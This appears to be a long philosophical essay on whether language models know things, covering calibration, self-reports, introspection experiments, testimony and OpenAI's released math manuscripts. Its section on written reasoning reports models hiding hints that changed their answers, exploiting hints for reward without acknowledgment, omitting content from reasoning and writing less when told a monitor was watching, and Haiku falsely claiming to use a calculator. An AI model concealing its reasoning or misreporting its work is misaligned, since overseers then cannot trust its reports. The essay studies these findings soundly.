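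Post-training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but the usual exams discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers simply as right or wrong, so a guess with any chance of success beats a blank. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

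$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90 percent, a mistake costs 9 points. (At 75 percent it costs 3, although the paper prints 2.)

The grading problem matters for justification because a model's exam score may not reflect its reliability. Suppose a model can recall the answers to 70 of 100 questions, and the other 30 ask for obscure birthdays. If it guesses the birthdays, it will score about 70, and about 30 percent of what it states will be false. If it abstains on them, it will also score 70, and everything it states will be true. The exam scores guessing at least as high as abstaining, but a reliabilist would much prefer the model that abstains. The exam also rewards guessing when a model encodes a birthday but can't recall it.

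The other 70 answers may still be justified. A student who bluffs about birthdays in an exam can still know the capital of Australia. Jack Lyons answers the generality problem by defining a process as the procedure that the mind actually carries out, together with the conditions that affect how well it works. By that definition, a network's invented dates count against its recall of common facts if it produces both by the same procedure, but not if the procedures differ. Large models seldom get often-mentioned facts such as Einstein's birthday wrong, which suggests that the procedures do differ, but only research on the workings of the network could establish this.

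### Repeating what everyone says

A model that says Canberra is the capital of Australia has never checked. It repeats a consensus in its training data, much as most people who have never been to Australia repeat what they have read or heard. For a reliabilist, justification can come from the people who wrote the text. Goldman held that a belief based on other beliefs is justified if those beliefs are justified and the step from them usually leads to a true belief when they are true. Sanford Goldberg extends this idea to what we learn from others, arguing that if a speaker's belief falls just short of being justified, so does the belief of a listener who takes the speaker's word for it, even if the listener did nothing wrong.

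Goldman also applies the idea to groups. A group's belief is justified if its members' beliefs are justified and the way of combining them is reliable. Training combines the statements of millions of writers, and whether it does so reliably depends on how independent they were. If 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of being right and decide independently, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If 100 of them copy the first, the majority is right 60 percent of the time. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text whether or not one page copied another, so a much-copied mistake can have the same effect on the model as wide agreement. Many people have good, separate reasons to know where Australia's parliament sits, which gives "Canberra" a kind of support that a popular myth lacks, however many pages repeat it.

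On this account, where a belief came from matters even if the believer has forgotten. In one of Goldman's examples, Sally read in a good newspaper that broccoli is healthy. She no longer remembers why she believes it, but her belief is still justified. It wouldn't be if she had read it in an untrustworthy paper. A model's parameters don't generally keep a record of sources, so a model is usually in Sally's position. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on invented articles about cakes are like the reader of the untrustworthy paper. Even if cakes did bake best at 450°F, those models would be right only because the invented claim happened to be true.

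### Mr. Truetemp

Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, counts reliabilism among the leading theories of justification but says it faces well-known problems. One is whether reliability is enough for justification. In an example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly implants a device in the head of a man called Mr. Truetemp. The device measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. He does not know why these thoughts come to him, and he never checks them against a thermometer. One day he correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees.

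Lehrer says that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, because he doesn't grasp that his thoughts about it are trustworthy. Luck can't be the reason, since the device works every time and his belief could not easily have been false. A chatbot that reliably answers "Canberra" without any idea of why it is right would have the same problem.

Reliabilists have several replies, most of which they developed for Laurence BonJour's similar case of Norman, who doesn't know he is clairvoyant. Goldman suggested that people judge a belief by comparing how it was formed with mental lists of good and bad processes, and that having a thought appear from nowhere resembles entries on the bad list. This explains why Truetemp seems ignorant, but it doesn't show that he is. It would also explain why people disagree about chatbots, which are too new to have a settled place on either list.

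Lyons replies that reliability is enough for a belief that doesn't rest on inference only if the system that produced the belief developed through both learning and innate constraints. Truetemp's belief fails this condition because surgeons implanted his device. A network's recall comes from training within a fixed architecture, which is at least similar to learning within innate limits. A fact that researchers insert by editing a weight matrix is much more like the implant. The condition also fits Radford's Jean, who seems to know the date of Elizabeth's death because he once learned it, whereas Truetemp never learned to tell the temperature.

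Juan Comesaña also requires the believer to have some evidence. Truetemp could get it by comparing his thoughts with a thermometer for a week, but not by checking each thought against the next one. Jonathan Vogel makes a similar point about Roxanne, who trusts her car's fuel gauge without ever having looked in the tank. Each time the gauge reads "full", she notes both the reading and that the tank is full, and she concludes that the gauge is accurate. Checking a model's answer of "Canberra" by having the model answer again is the same mistake. A high stated confidence would help only if an independent check had shown that the model is right more often when it states high confidence.

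## What a model can report about its own knowledge

Researchers can check some of what a model writes about itself by looking inside the model, much as a driver could check a fuel gauge by looking in the tank. Suppose a chatbot names Canberra as the capital of Australia. It might add that it is sure, that it ruled out Sydney because Sydney is only the largest city, or that Melbourne is on its mind as it writes. The first remark is about whether the model knows the capital, the second is about how it arrived at the answer, and the third is about what its activations contain at that moment. Any one of these remarks could be right and the others wrong, whether they are taken to describe the network, the conversation or the character.

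### Saying "I know this"

"I know the capital of Australia" is true if the model knows it, so the three views can disagree about whether the statement is true. On the storage view, a model's reply that it doesn't know which band first played at the Boardwalk club is false if its parameters hold the fact in a usable form. On the access view, "I know" amounts to a prediction about how the model would answer other suitable questions on the subject. On the output view, if a model writes that it knows the capital and then names it, the claim is false at first and becomes true a few words later, when the model names the capital.

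Researchers usually ask for a percentage instead of a yes or no. Stated confidence is *calibrated* if answers given with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time, and so on for every other figure. Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 78 right:

| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on 60 questions, 60% on 40 | 54 of the 60, 24 of the 40 | 0.150 |
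| B | 78% on all 100 | 78 | 0.172 |
| C | 99% on all 100 | 78 | 0.216 |

A and B are both calibrated, but only A helps a user decide which answers to check. The Brier score reflects this difference as well as C's overconfidence. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence *c* and the result *o*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

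A lower score is better. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and always states 25 percent confidence scores 0.1875, which is better than C's score, even though C is right three times as often.

Real models do this too. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and several with reasonable accuracy got worse Brier scores than calibrated guessing would. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Two models beat the human tester, but a comparison with only one person is weak evidence. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models weren't always better. Small models are much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that when researchers simply ask chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to state their confidence as a percentage, over 90 percent of the replies are close to the maximum, whether or not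 the answer is right.

The network often contains better information than the model's stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' activations encode a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer is right, but that stated confidence follows a different direction in the activations. The cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04, where 1 means they coincide and 0 means they are unrelated. When the researchers read the internal estimate and steered the stated confidence to match it, calibration improved substantially.

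It isn't clear what the stated percentage tracks. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes results suggesting that models partly imitate how people in the training text express confidence. On the access view, a model like this carries information about its own reliability but can't use it when stating a percentage, much as Gemma carried some information about the Volvo B58 that it couldn't put into an answer.

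### Declining to answer

A chatbot can say that it doesn't know instead of giving a low percentage. In a 2025 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues showed part of how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized and wrote that it could find no record of him. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". The researchers found a group of activation patterns, which they labelled "can't answer", that seems to be active by default when a user asks a question. Other patterns, labelled "known answer", suppress this group when the person or topic is familiar. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" patterns for the question about Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random (chess, in one case).

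But the model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he had no part in writing. The "known answer" patterns were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these patterns strongly enough, the model declined to answer. At least in these examples, whether Haiku says "I don't know" depends more on how familiar the subject is than on whether it has the fact. The researchers had to use unusually strong interventions, and switching on the patterns for unknown names didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, so they have probably found only part of the mechanism.

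A model can also write down a doubt and then ignore it. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested reasoning models from early 2025 on questions that lacked a necessary fact, such as how much change a customer got when the price wasn't given. Most of the models wrote very early in their reasoning that the question might have no solution, but they declined to answer only a small share of such questions. Exams that reward guessing, which Kalai and colleagues criticize, would encourage this behaviour.

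### Asking whether it is so

People rarely look inward to find out what they believe. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans gave the example of someone asked whether they think there will be a third world war. To answer, they consider the same things, such as armies and governments, that they would if asked whether there will be one.

A language model can report a belief without detecting anything about its own internal state. If someone asks whether it believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it can work out whether Canberra is the capital and put "I believe that" in front of the result. The report will usually match how the model answers other questions about the capital.

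Evans's procedure works for belief but not for knowledge, because a model can put "I believe that" in front of a falsehood. It also doesn't always give the right level of confidence. A model can estimate the chance of rain tomorrow by thinking about the weather, but to estimate the chance that it has remembered a date correctly, it has to consider its record with dates as well as the history.

Richard Moran developed Evans's idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). He argues that when people say what they believe, they are normally making up their minds, not reporting a belief they found by looking inward. He contrasts this with a patient who accepts her analyst's evidence that she feels betrayed, although she sees no betrayal when she considers the facts. She has learned about her own attitude from evidence, as anyone else could.

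Moran's account fits the output view, because a model facing a hard question may have no settled opinion until it writes one. But a person who makes up their mind usually keeps that opinion for a while, whereas Smolin and Wilder found that a model's stated probabilities depend partly on the reasoning it has just written. When a model writes "I believe", the statement may therefore be true only of that conversation.

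### Explaining an answer

A model's description of how it reached an answer is true if the steps it describes are the ones that produced the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues compared the description with the actual steps when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of activation patterns estimated that the sum was about 92. Another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

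The researchers have good evidence for their account. The same "6 plus 9" pattern was active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960, which amounts to adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced it with a "9 plus 9" pattern, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes, and that it learned the explanations by imitating those in its training text.

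People also give explanations that don't match what they did. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers favoured pairs further to the right, and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using common ideas about why anyone would act that way, which an onlooker could apply equally well. Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 fits this description, because anyone who went to school would have guessed the same.

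This result fits easily with the storage view, because a model's parameters can hold a way of adding and, separately, the explanation of addition taught in school. On the access view, adding and explaining how are also separate abilities, so a model that can do the first may not be able to do the second. On the output view, a model should do much better once it has written its steps down, because it can read them back.

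The steps a model writes aren't always the ones that produced its answer. When Haiku was asked for the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It didn't have one, and the researchers' tracing suggests that it guessed. When a user proposed an answer to a similar problem, Haiku chose steps that would lead to that answer. For the square root of 0.64, however, the written steps matched the computation.

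### What written reasoning leaves out

Tracing a network's computation is slow, so researchers often test written reasoning without looking inside the network. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known test, which Chen and colleagues ran in 2025. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to one option. The hint could be the user's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, a visual pattern, a label in the question's metadata, code that appeared to grade the answer, or information obtained unethically. If the hint changed the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

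Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

Young ran the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and found much more variation. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged 39.7 percent of the hints that changed its answers, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 89.9 percent. A model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge following their own supposed earlier answer (35.5 percent) or the user's opinion (53.9 percent). The scores also depend on who or what marks them. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 changed answers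 gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Another study that Young cites suggests that the kind of influence also matters. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. One possible reason is that a misleading hint conflicts with the rest of the model's reasoning, which gives the model something to discuss, while a helpful hint fits in and needs no comment. If so, a high score on misleading hints is weak evidence of how a model reports influences that lead it to the right answer.

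Final answers leave out still more. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 percent of the answers users would see. A final answer is a summary and omits most of the reasoning anyway, so these figures don't show that the models "systematically suppress" the information, as Young infers. But someone who reads only the answer gets a less complete account of where it came from.

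Models can sometimes find faults in their reasoning afterwards. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected answers that depended on blatantly illogical steps, without planting any hints in the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded its own reasoning in a separate chat, it flagged a step in all 13 questions where people had confirmed such an error. The paper takes results like this to suggest that the strongest models are aware of these errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions, so it may just grade harshly. And a model that reads its old reasoning in a new chat has only the text to go on, like any other reader.

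Written reasoning may also become less revealing as models gain control over it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. In one test, the researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had trouble keeping it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. The models were following explicit instructions, and the Institute gives no figures for how often they omit things in ordinary use.

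Wang, Low, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI identify reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models as likely causes of this control. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. As models get better at leaving things out of their reasoning and at solving problems without writing any steps, a factor's absence from the reasoning becomes weaker evidence that it played no part in the answer.

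### Planting a concept

A model's statement that it is thinking about dust is true if its activations represent dust at that moment. Its parameters don't change when this happens, so on the storage view the model can have at most a stored ability to make such reports. On the access view, the model knows what it is representing if it can reliably report it. On the output view, it can't know this before it writes the report.

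To test such reports, researchers need to know what the activations contain. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore put known content into them. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "dust". Lindsey then added the resulting pattern, which represents dust, to the model's activations during a different conversation. In that conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the full prompt.

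A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported a thought before mentioning the word, and identified the right concept. With the best settings and 50 random words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. When nothing had been planted, none of the publicly released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials. The planted patterns didn't make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so the successes weren't just a general tendency to say yes.

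Some of the failures are odd. When "ocean" was planted, the model wrote that it detected nothing and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". When "vegetables" was planted too strongly, the model didn't answer the question and instead wrote that fruits and vegetables are good for it.

Suppose a model detects a fifth of planted concepts and never gives a false alarm. In 100 trials, half of them with a planted concept, it would say yes 10 times and no 90 times. Every yes would be right, but 40 of the 90 denials would be wrong. We could therefore believe the model when it says yes, but on the access view it wouldn't be dependable enough to count as knowing what it represents.

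Lindsey sets four requirements for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so a model that calls itself a language model only because it was trained to doesn't qualify. The model can't have worked out the answer by reading its own text. It must also register the state internally before or while reporting it. For example, if researchers push a model towards the word "love" and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", it may have recognised nothing until the word appeared. The fourth requirement conflicts with the output view, on which the report would be the first instance of the knowledge. Lindsey says the experiments don't directly show that models meet this requirement.

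Another of Lindsey's experiments is relevant to Otto's notebook because it tests whether a model can recognise words as its own. The researchers inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as Opus 4.1's reply, then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. But when they also planted the concept of bread in its activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as intended. So the model seems to check a reply against its earlier activations, and can sometimes tell that a word in its context isn't one it was about to write.

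### Noticing that something is odd

Other researchers have reproduced the basic result in open models, but disagree about what it means. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald planted 821 concepts in a Qwen and a Llama model. Both models often detected that something was there, and neither gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for one model and 50 for the other). But they often named the wrong concept, with "apple" a common guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something has happened but can't reliably tell what it was.

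Even if a model's output names the planted concept correctly, that is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a planted pattern for dust makes the word "dust" more likely in almost any sentence. A model that has detected only that something is unusual could begin "Yes, a thought about" and then finish with "dust" simply because the pattern made that word more likely, as in the example about love. The best evidence for introspection is therefore the initial "yes," which reports that the model detected something.

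*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) also questions the yes answers. It accepts that models detect planted concepts accurately, but asks whether they represent their own states or only react to an irregularity and report it. A person can likewise say that a recording sounds wrong without thinking about their own hearing. A model would meet Lindsey's last requirement only if it represented its own state, and a yes alone is compatible with either explanation.

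The results also vary a good deal with prompting and training. Before post-training, the Claude models that Lindsey tested gave so many false alarms that they showed no net ability. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a document about introspection made a Qwen model more accurate, but a similar document cut a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. It also describes an experiment in which removing activation patterns linked to refusing requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. Some models may therefore be able to detect more than they usually report.

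Training can raise the figures further. *Can LLMs Introspect?* mentions a Qwen model that, after training for this task, detected 95.5 percent of planted patterns with no false alarms, but warns that such training may create a new mechanism instead of revealing an existing ability. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives slightly more favourable evidence. It found a moderate overlap between the parts of a network that report planted signals and those that report natural ones, so the skill may not be limited to artificial cases.

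### Whether a model has better access to itself

People seem to know their own minds in a way that nobody else can, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can usually recognise without watching their own behaviour. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that some accounts of introspection, including Nisbett and Wilson's, give privileged access a smaller role. The paper proposes a "lightweight" definition for models, under which a self-report counts as introspective if it gives some insight into the model's workings and is based on what is happening inside the model at the time.

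Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think the lightweight definition of introspection is too generous. On their definition, introspection has to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models to judge the temperature setting used to generate their text. A model can infer from its own wild text that the temperature was high, which looks like introspection on the lightweight definition. But models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models.

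It is reasonable to require that a model report on itself better than an outsider could, but temperature is a poor test of this. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network can detect it only through the tokens that come out. Planted concepts are a better test, because the text contains no trace of them before the model replies. When Opus 4.1 correctly names a planted concept, as it sometimes does, it reports something that no reader of the conversation could have known.

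Researchers can already get a better estimate of whether an answer is right from a model's activations than from the confidence it states, and running a probe on the activations takes very little computation. Ashuach and colleagues found that, for this purpose, even another model's activations are usually about as useful as the model's own. Current models therefore have little or no privileged access to their own knowledge compared with someone who has these tools. Most users have only the text, though, and for them a model's report could still be informative if somebody has checked how often such reports are right.

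## Whether the text can be knowledge without a knower

People learn the temperature from thermometers, which don't know anything. A reader might learn the capital of Australia from a model's text in the same way, even if the model doesn't know it. Some philosophers go further and hold that a text can itself be knowledge, whoever or whatever produced it.

### Popper's tables of logarithms

Karl Popper made the best-known case for knowledge without a knower in a 1967 lecture, *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*. He separated people's states of mind from the contents of their theories, problems and arguments, and called those contents objective knowledge. A written theory has consequences that its author may never have noticed. In one of Popper's examples, a computer prints books of logarithms and libraries store them. Nobody will ever look at some of the figures, but Popper held that every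 figure contains objective knowledge because somebody *could* understand it.

Popper imagined two disasters to show how much such contents matter. In the first, people lose their machines and everything they have learned about using them, but keep their libraries and the ability to learn from books. They could eventually rebuild their world. In the second, they lose the libraries too, and rebuilding would take thousands of years.

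An obvious reply is that Popper's survivors can still read. A library would not help them if they couldn't learn from it, so the example fits the view that books are only a means to knowledge and that knowing begins when someone reads them. Most people would say the same about the encyclopedia that stores facts without knowing them.

Part of this dispute is about a word, and Popper said he didn't care whether he was entitled to call the figures knowledge. But his objective knowledge includes false theories, which the ordinary sense of "knowledge" excludes. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has content and consequences too, so his account can't separate a model's true sentences from its false ones. He does seem right that a text's content doesn't depend on what anyone has noticed about it, just as a sign error in a proof is there before anybody finds it.

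### Informants and sources of information

Edward Craig argues in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) that people need the word "know" because they depend on one another for information and have to identify who can be trusted to provide it. On his account, calling someone a knower roughly means recommending them as an informant.

Craig distinguishes informants from mere sources of information. A tree is a source of information about its own age, because anyone can cut it down and count the rings. A person can also be a mere source, as when a colleague walks in with a dripping umbrella and others can tell that it is raining without being told. An informant understands what the questioner wants to find out and tells them.

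Like an informant, a chatbot responds to the question and often to the purpose behind it. But someone who relies on it only because its measured error rate is low treats it like the tree. The undated essay *Large Language Epistemology* similarly contrasts textbooks with people. We trust a textbook, which knows nothing, because we trust its authors, but we trust a person only if they know what they are talking about. The essay argues that a model fits neither pattern neatly, because it has no set of authors to vouch for its answers and, unlike people with firm beliefs, it tends to back down when challenged.

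So a reader needs some other account of what they are relying on. They could treat the output as testimony, an instrument's reading, or a passage from a library, and they would need a different reason to trust it in each case.

### Learning from someone who doesn't believe it

*The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) compares hearing from an honest friend that the main road is closed with hearing it from a new neighbour you have never met. Reductionists about testimony think you need positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable, which you have only for the friend. Anti-reductionists think you may believe the neighbour too, as long as nothing counts against it. Elizabeth Fricker, a reductionist, says a hearer should always assess whether the speaker is sincere and competent on the subject.

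Researchers can test a model's competence, but it is hard to say what its sincerity would be. An example from Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) suggests that sincerity may not be necessary for passing on knowledge. Stella is a creationist schoolteacher who thinks her duty is to present what the evidence best supports, so she teaches her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils seem to learn this from her, though she doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it. Lackey concludes that what matters is whether a speaker's *statements* are reliable. If so, a model with no beliefs could still give its readers knowledge.

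But other people knew what Stella taught. Biologists worked it out, and she passed it on. People also already know that Canberra is the capital of Australia when a model writes it, but nobody already knows a new theorem when a model proves it. Lackey has a stranger example that is closer to the theorem case. Bertha lies compulsively about the animals she sees, and a surgeon gives her a brain lesion that makes her misperceive them. The two faults cancel out, so her reports are almost always true. Nobody else has seen the deer she reports, yet Lackey thinks a listener can learn from her that there was one. This is harder to accept than Stella's case, for much the same reason that Mr. Truetemp doesn't seem to know the temperature. It becomes easier if the listener has checked some of Bertha's earlier reports, but then the listener is treating her more like a gauge than a witness.

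DuVall concludes that language models can be credible experts in limited circumstances but aren't credible as ordinary testifiers, so a belief based only on a model's testimony isn't justified.

### Whether anyone answers for the text

A 2025 essay by TsviBT, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, denies that a model's text is testimony. When people assert something, they stake some of their reputation on it, and others keep track of how often they are right. Listeners can also question them and trace a claim to its source. Suppose David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If both heard it from Eve, David has only one witness, and he can find this out by asking. TsviBT argues that a model's text offers nothing like this because it consists of unsourced summaries of what people roughly agree on.

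Some of this is too strong, since a chatbot does respond to follow-up questions, and one with a search tool can look for sources. The point about reputation is better. Researchers keep detailed records of how often models are right, but we can't show that a bad record harms a model in any way it cares about. The company that sells the model does have something to lose, but companies commonly print a notice under the chat window that the chatbot can make mistakes, which is close to refusing responsibility for any particular reply.

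There is also a case that models do assert things. Cappelen and Dever start by observing that ChatGPT answers questions, and answering a question with a plain statement normally means asserting that statement. People treat the reply as right or wrong, and the chatbot corrects itself when they object. Williamson's rule that one should assert only what one knows seems to apply, since confidently making things up is a fault in a chatbot but not in a novelist.

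People also call clocks wrong, so holding something to a standard doesn't make it a speaker. The argument is stronger for models than for clocks, because post-training adjusts models towards the standard and some models decline to answer when they don't recognise a name. Models may therefore do something close to asserting. But testimony also requires a speaker who is answerable, and nobody is answerable for most of what chatbots write.

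TsviBT also points out that, even if models turn out to have minds, someone who posts a model's text under their own name isn't giving their own testimony, and misleads readers who think they are.

### The charge of "bullshit"

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater use the word in Harry Frankfurt's sense, in which a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is, while a liar pays attention to it in order to hide it. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because its makers designed it to produce text that looks human-written. Whether it is also hard bullshit depends on whether ChatGPT has intentions.

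*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that Hicks and colleagues confuse how a text looks with what its producer intends. That may be a good objection to the hard version of their claim, but the soft version doesn't depend on intentions. The reply even concedes that ChatGPT can only simulate a concern for truth.

Millière and Buckner give a better answer when they warn that a network trained to predict tokens may do more than predict them. The training may give it mechanisms that respond to what is true, and post-training then rewards honesty among other things. Whether it has such mechanisms is a question for experiments, and the results so far are mixed. The charge of bullshit fits some outputs very well and others badly. Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have computed a cosine with a calculator it did not have, but it gave its real steps for the square root of 0.64.

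The charge also matters less to readers who can check the text themselves, because it concerns how the text came about. Someone who can check a proof line by line doesn't need to know whether its author cared about the truth.

### A reading from an instrument

To trust a thermometer, we need evidence that it was accurate when tested and that conditions now are similar enough, but we don't need to think it is sincere. For a model, the equivalent evidence is a measured success rate on questions like the one at hand.

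The difficulty is deciding which questions are "like the one at hand". A thermometer measures one quantity over a printed range, but a chatbot answers questions about capitals, bus manufacturers and kidney disease with equal fluency, and its accuracy about capitals is poor evidence of its accuracy about bus manufacturers. The reliability conditions from the earlier discussion of luck therefore also apply to the reader, who has to judge which questions are close to this one.

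### A passage from a library

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology that, like libraries and printing presses, passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald call this view bibliotechnism and first try to defend it. Suppose a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a faulty photocopier. "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, though nobody meant to make the copy, because the word traces back to an author who was referring to him.

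Models mostly write new sentences instead of copying old ones, so the view must also explain how those sentences get their meaning. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces the name in a sentence with another name. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", a new sentence that still means something. The words get their meaning from the original texts, and the program preserves the pattern that makes the sentence intelligible. They argue that something similar could explain how a model's new sentences have meaning without the model meaning anything.

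The Obama sentence is also false. Unlike a photocopier, a program that recombines true sentences can produce one that is meaningful but false. If a model is a library, a reader is justified in trusting a sentence from it when the sentence has a good source and the model hasn't altered the content, so in practice the reader has to find the source.

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the library view. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for them, and give true facts under that name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the reaction against the Reign of Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so its reference can't have come from the training text. A harder case would be a model that draws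 a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, since those parts wouldn't have existed before. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be able to do this but hadn't established that they could.

A defender of the library view can look elsewhere for a human intention that gives the text meaning. A precise thermometer can show a temperature nobody has thought about, and its reading has meaning because its makers intended the numbers to stand for temperatures. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first team's model wrote meaningful text. Perhaps the meaning comes from the user's intention, since the user asked for the name. Lederman and Mahowald answer that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if a random generator had produced the prompt by chance. They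 think the defender's best option is to appeal to how readers understand the text, though this has to explain why words the wind happens to trace in sand mean nothing.

A simpler explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. For an interpretationist, if this explains the model's behaviour well, that is evidence that it has intentions and beliefs. The argument is weakest for the random prompt, because not everyone will share the intuition that the name still refers to anyone. But invented names are common in mathematics, where people constantly define and label new objects, and models now write mathematics.

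### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. Anyone who took the three papers as separate support for one another would have made David's mistake about Carol and Bob.

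The library view is hard to reconcile with this release. *Large Language Epistemology* claims that a model can be no more reliable than the literature it draws on, but a proof of an open problem isn't in the literature. The essay makes an exception for programs that play chess and Go, because the whole world of the game is available to them. Mathematics is arguably similar, since a computer can check a proof without using anything outside it.

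Testimony fits better, provided that the speaker is OpenAI. Withdrawing a paper is what an answerable author does. *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Scientific American, 2026) reports that when the company published earlier results in August, a spokesperson said it took responsibility for their correctness. OpenAI was more guarded about the October release, warning that results without a formal version might contain mistakes (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

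How far to trust those results depends on how OpenAI selected them. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Suppose, with invented figures, that the model solved 350 of them and wrote a flawed proof for each of the rest, and that OpenAI's screening caught 99 percent of the flawed proofs. About 37 would get through, so nearly one in ten of the posted results would be wrong. The three withdrawals are weak evidence of the real figure, because they reflect one day of checking.

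### What the proof checker checks

About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, explains what this code can and can't establish.

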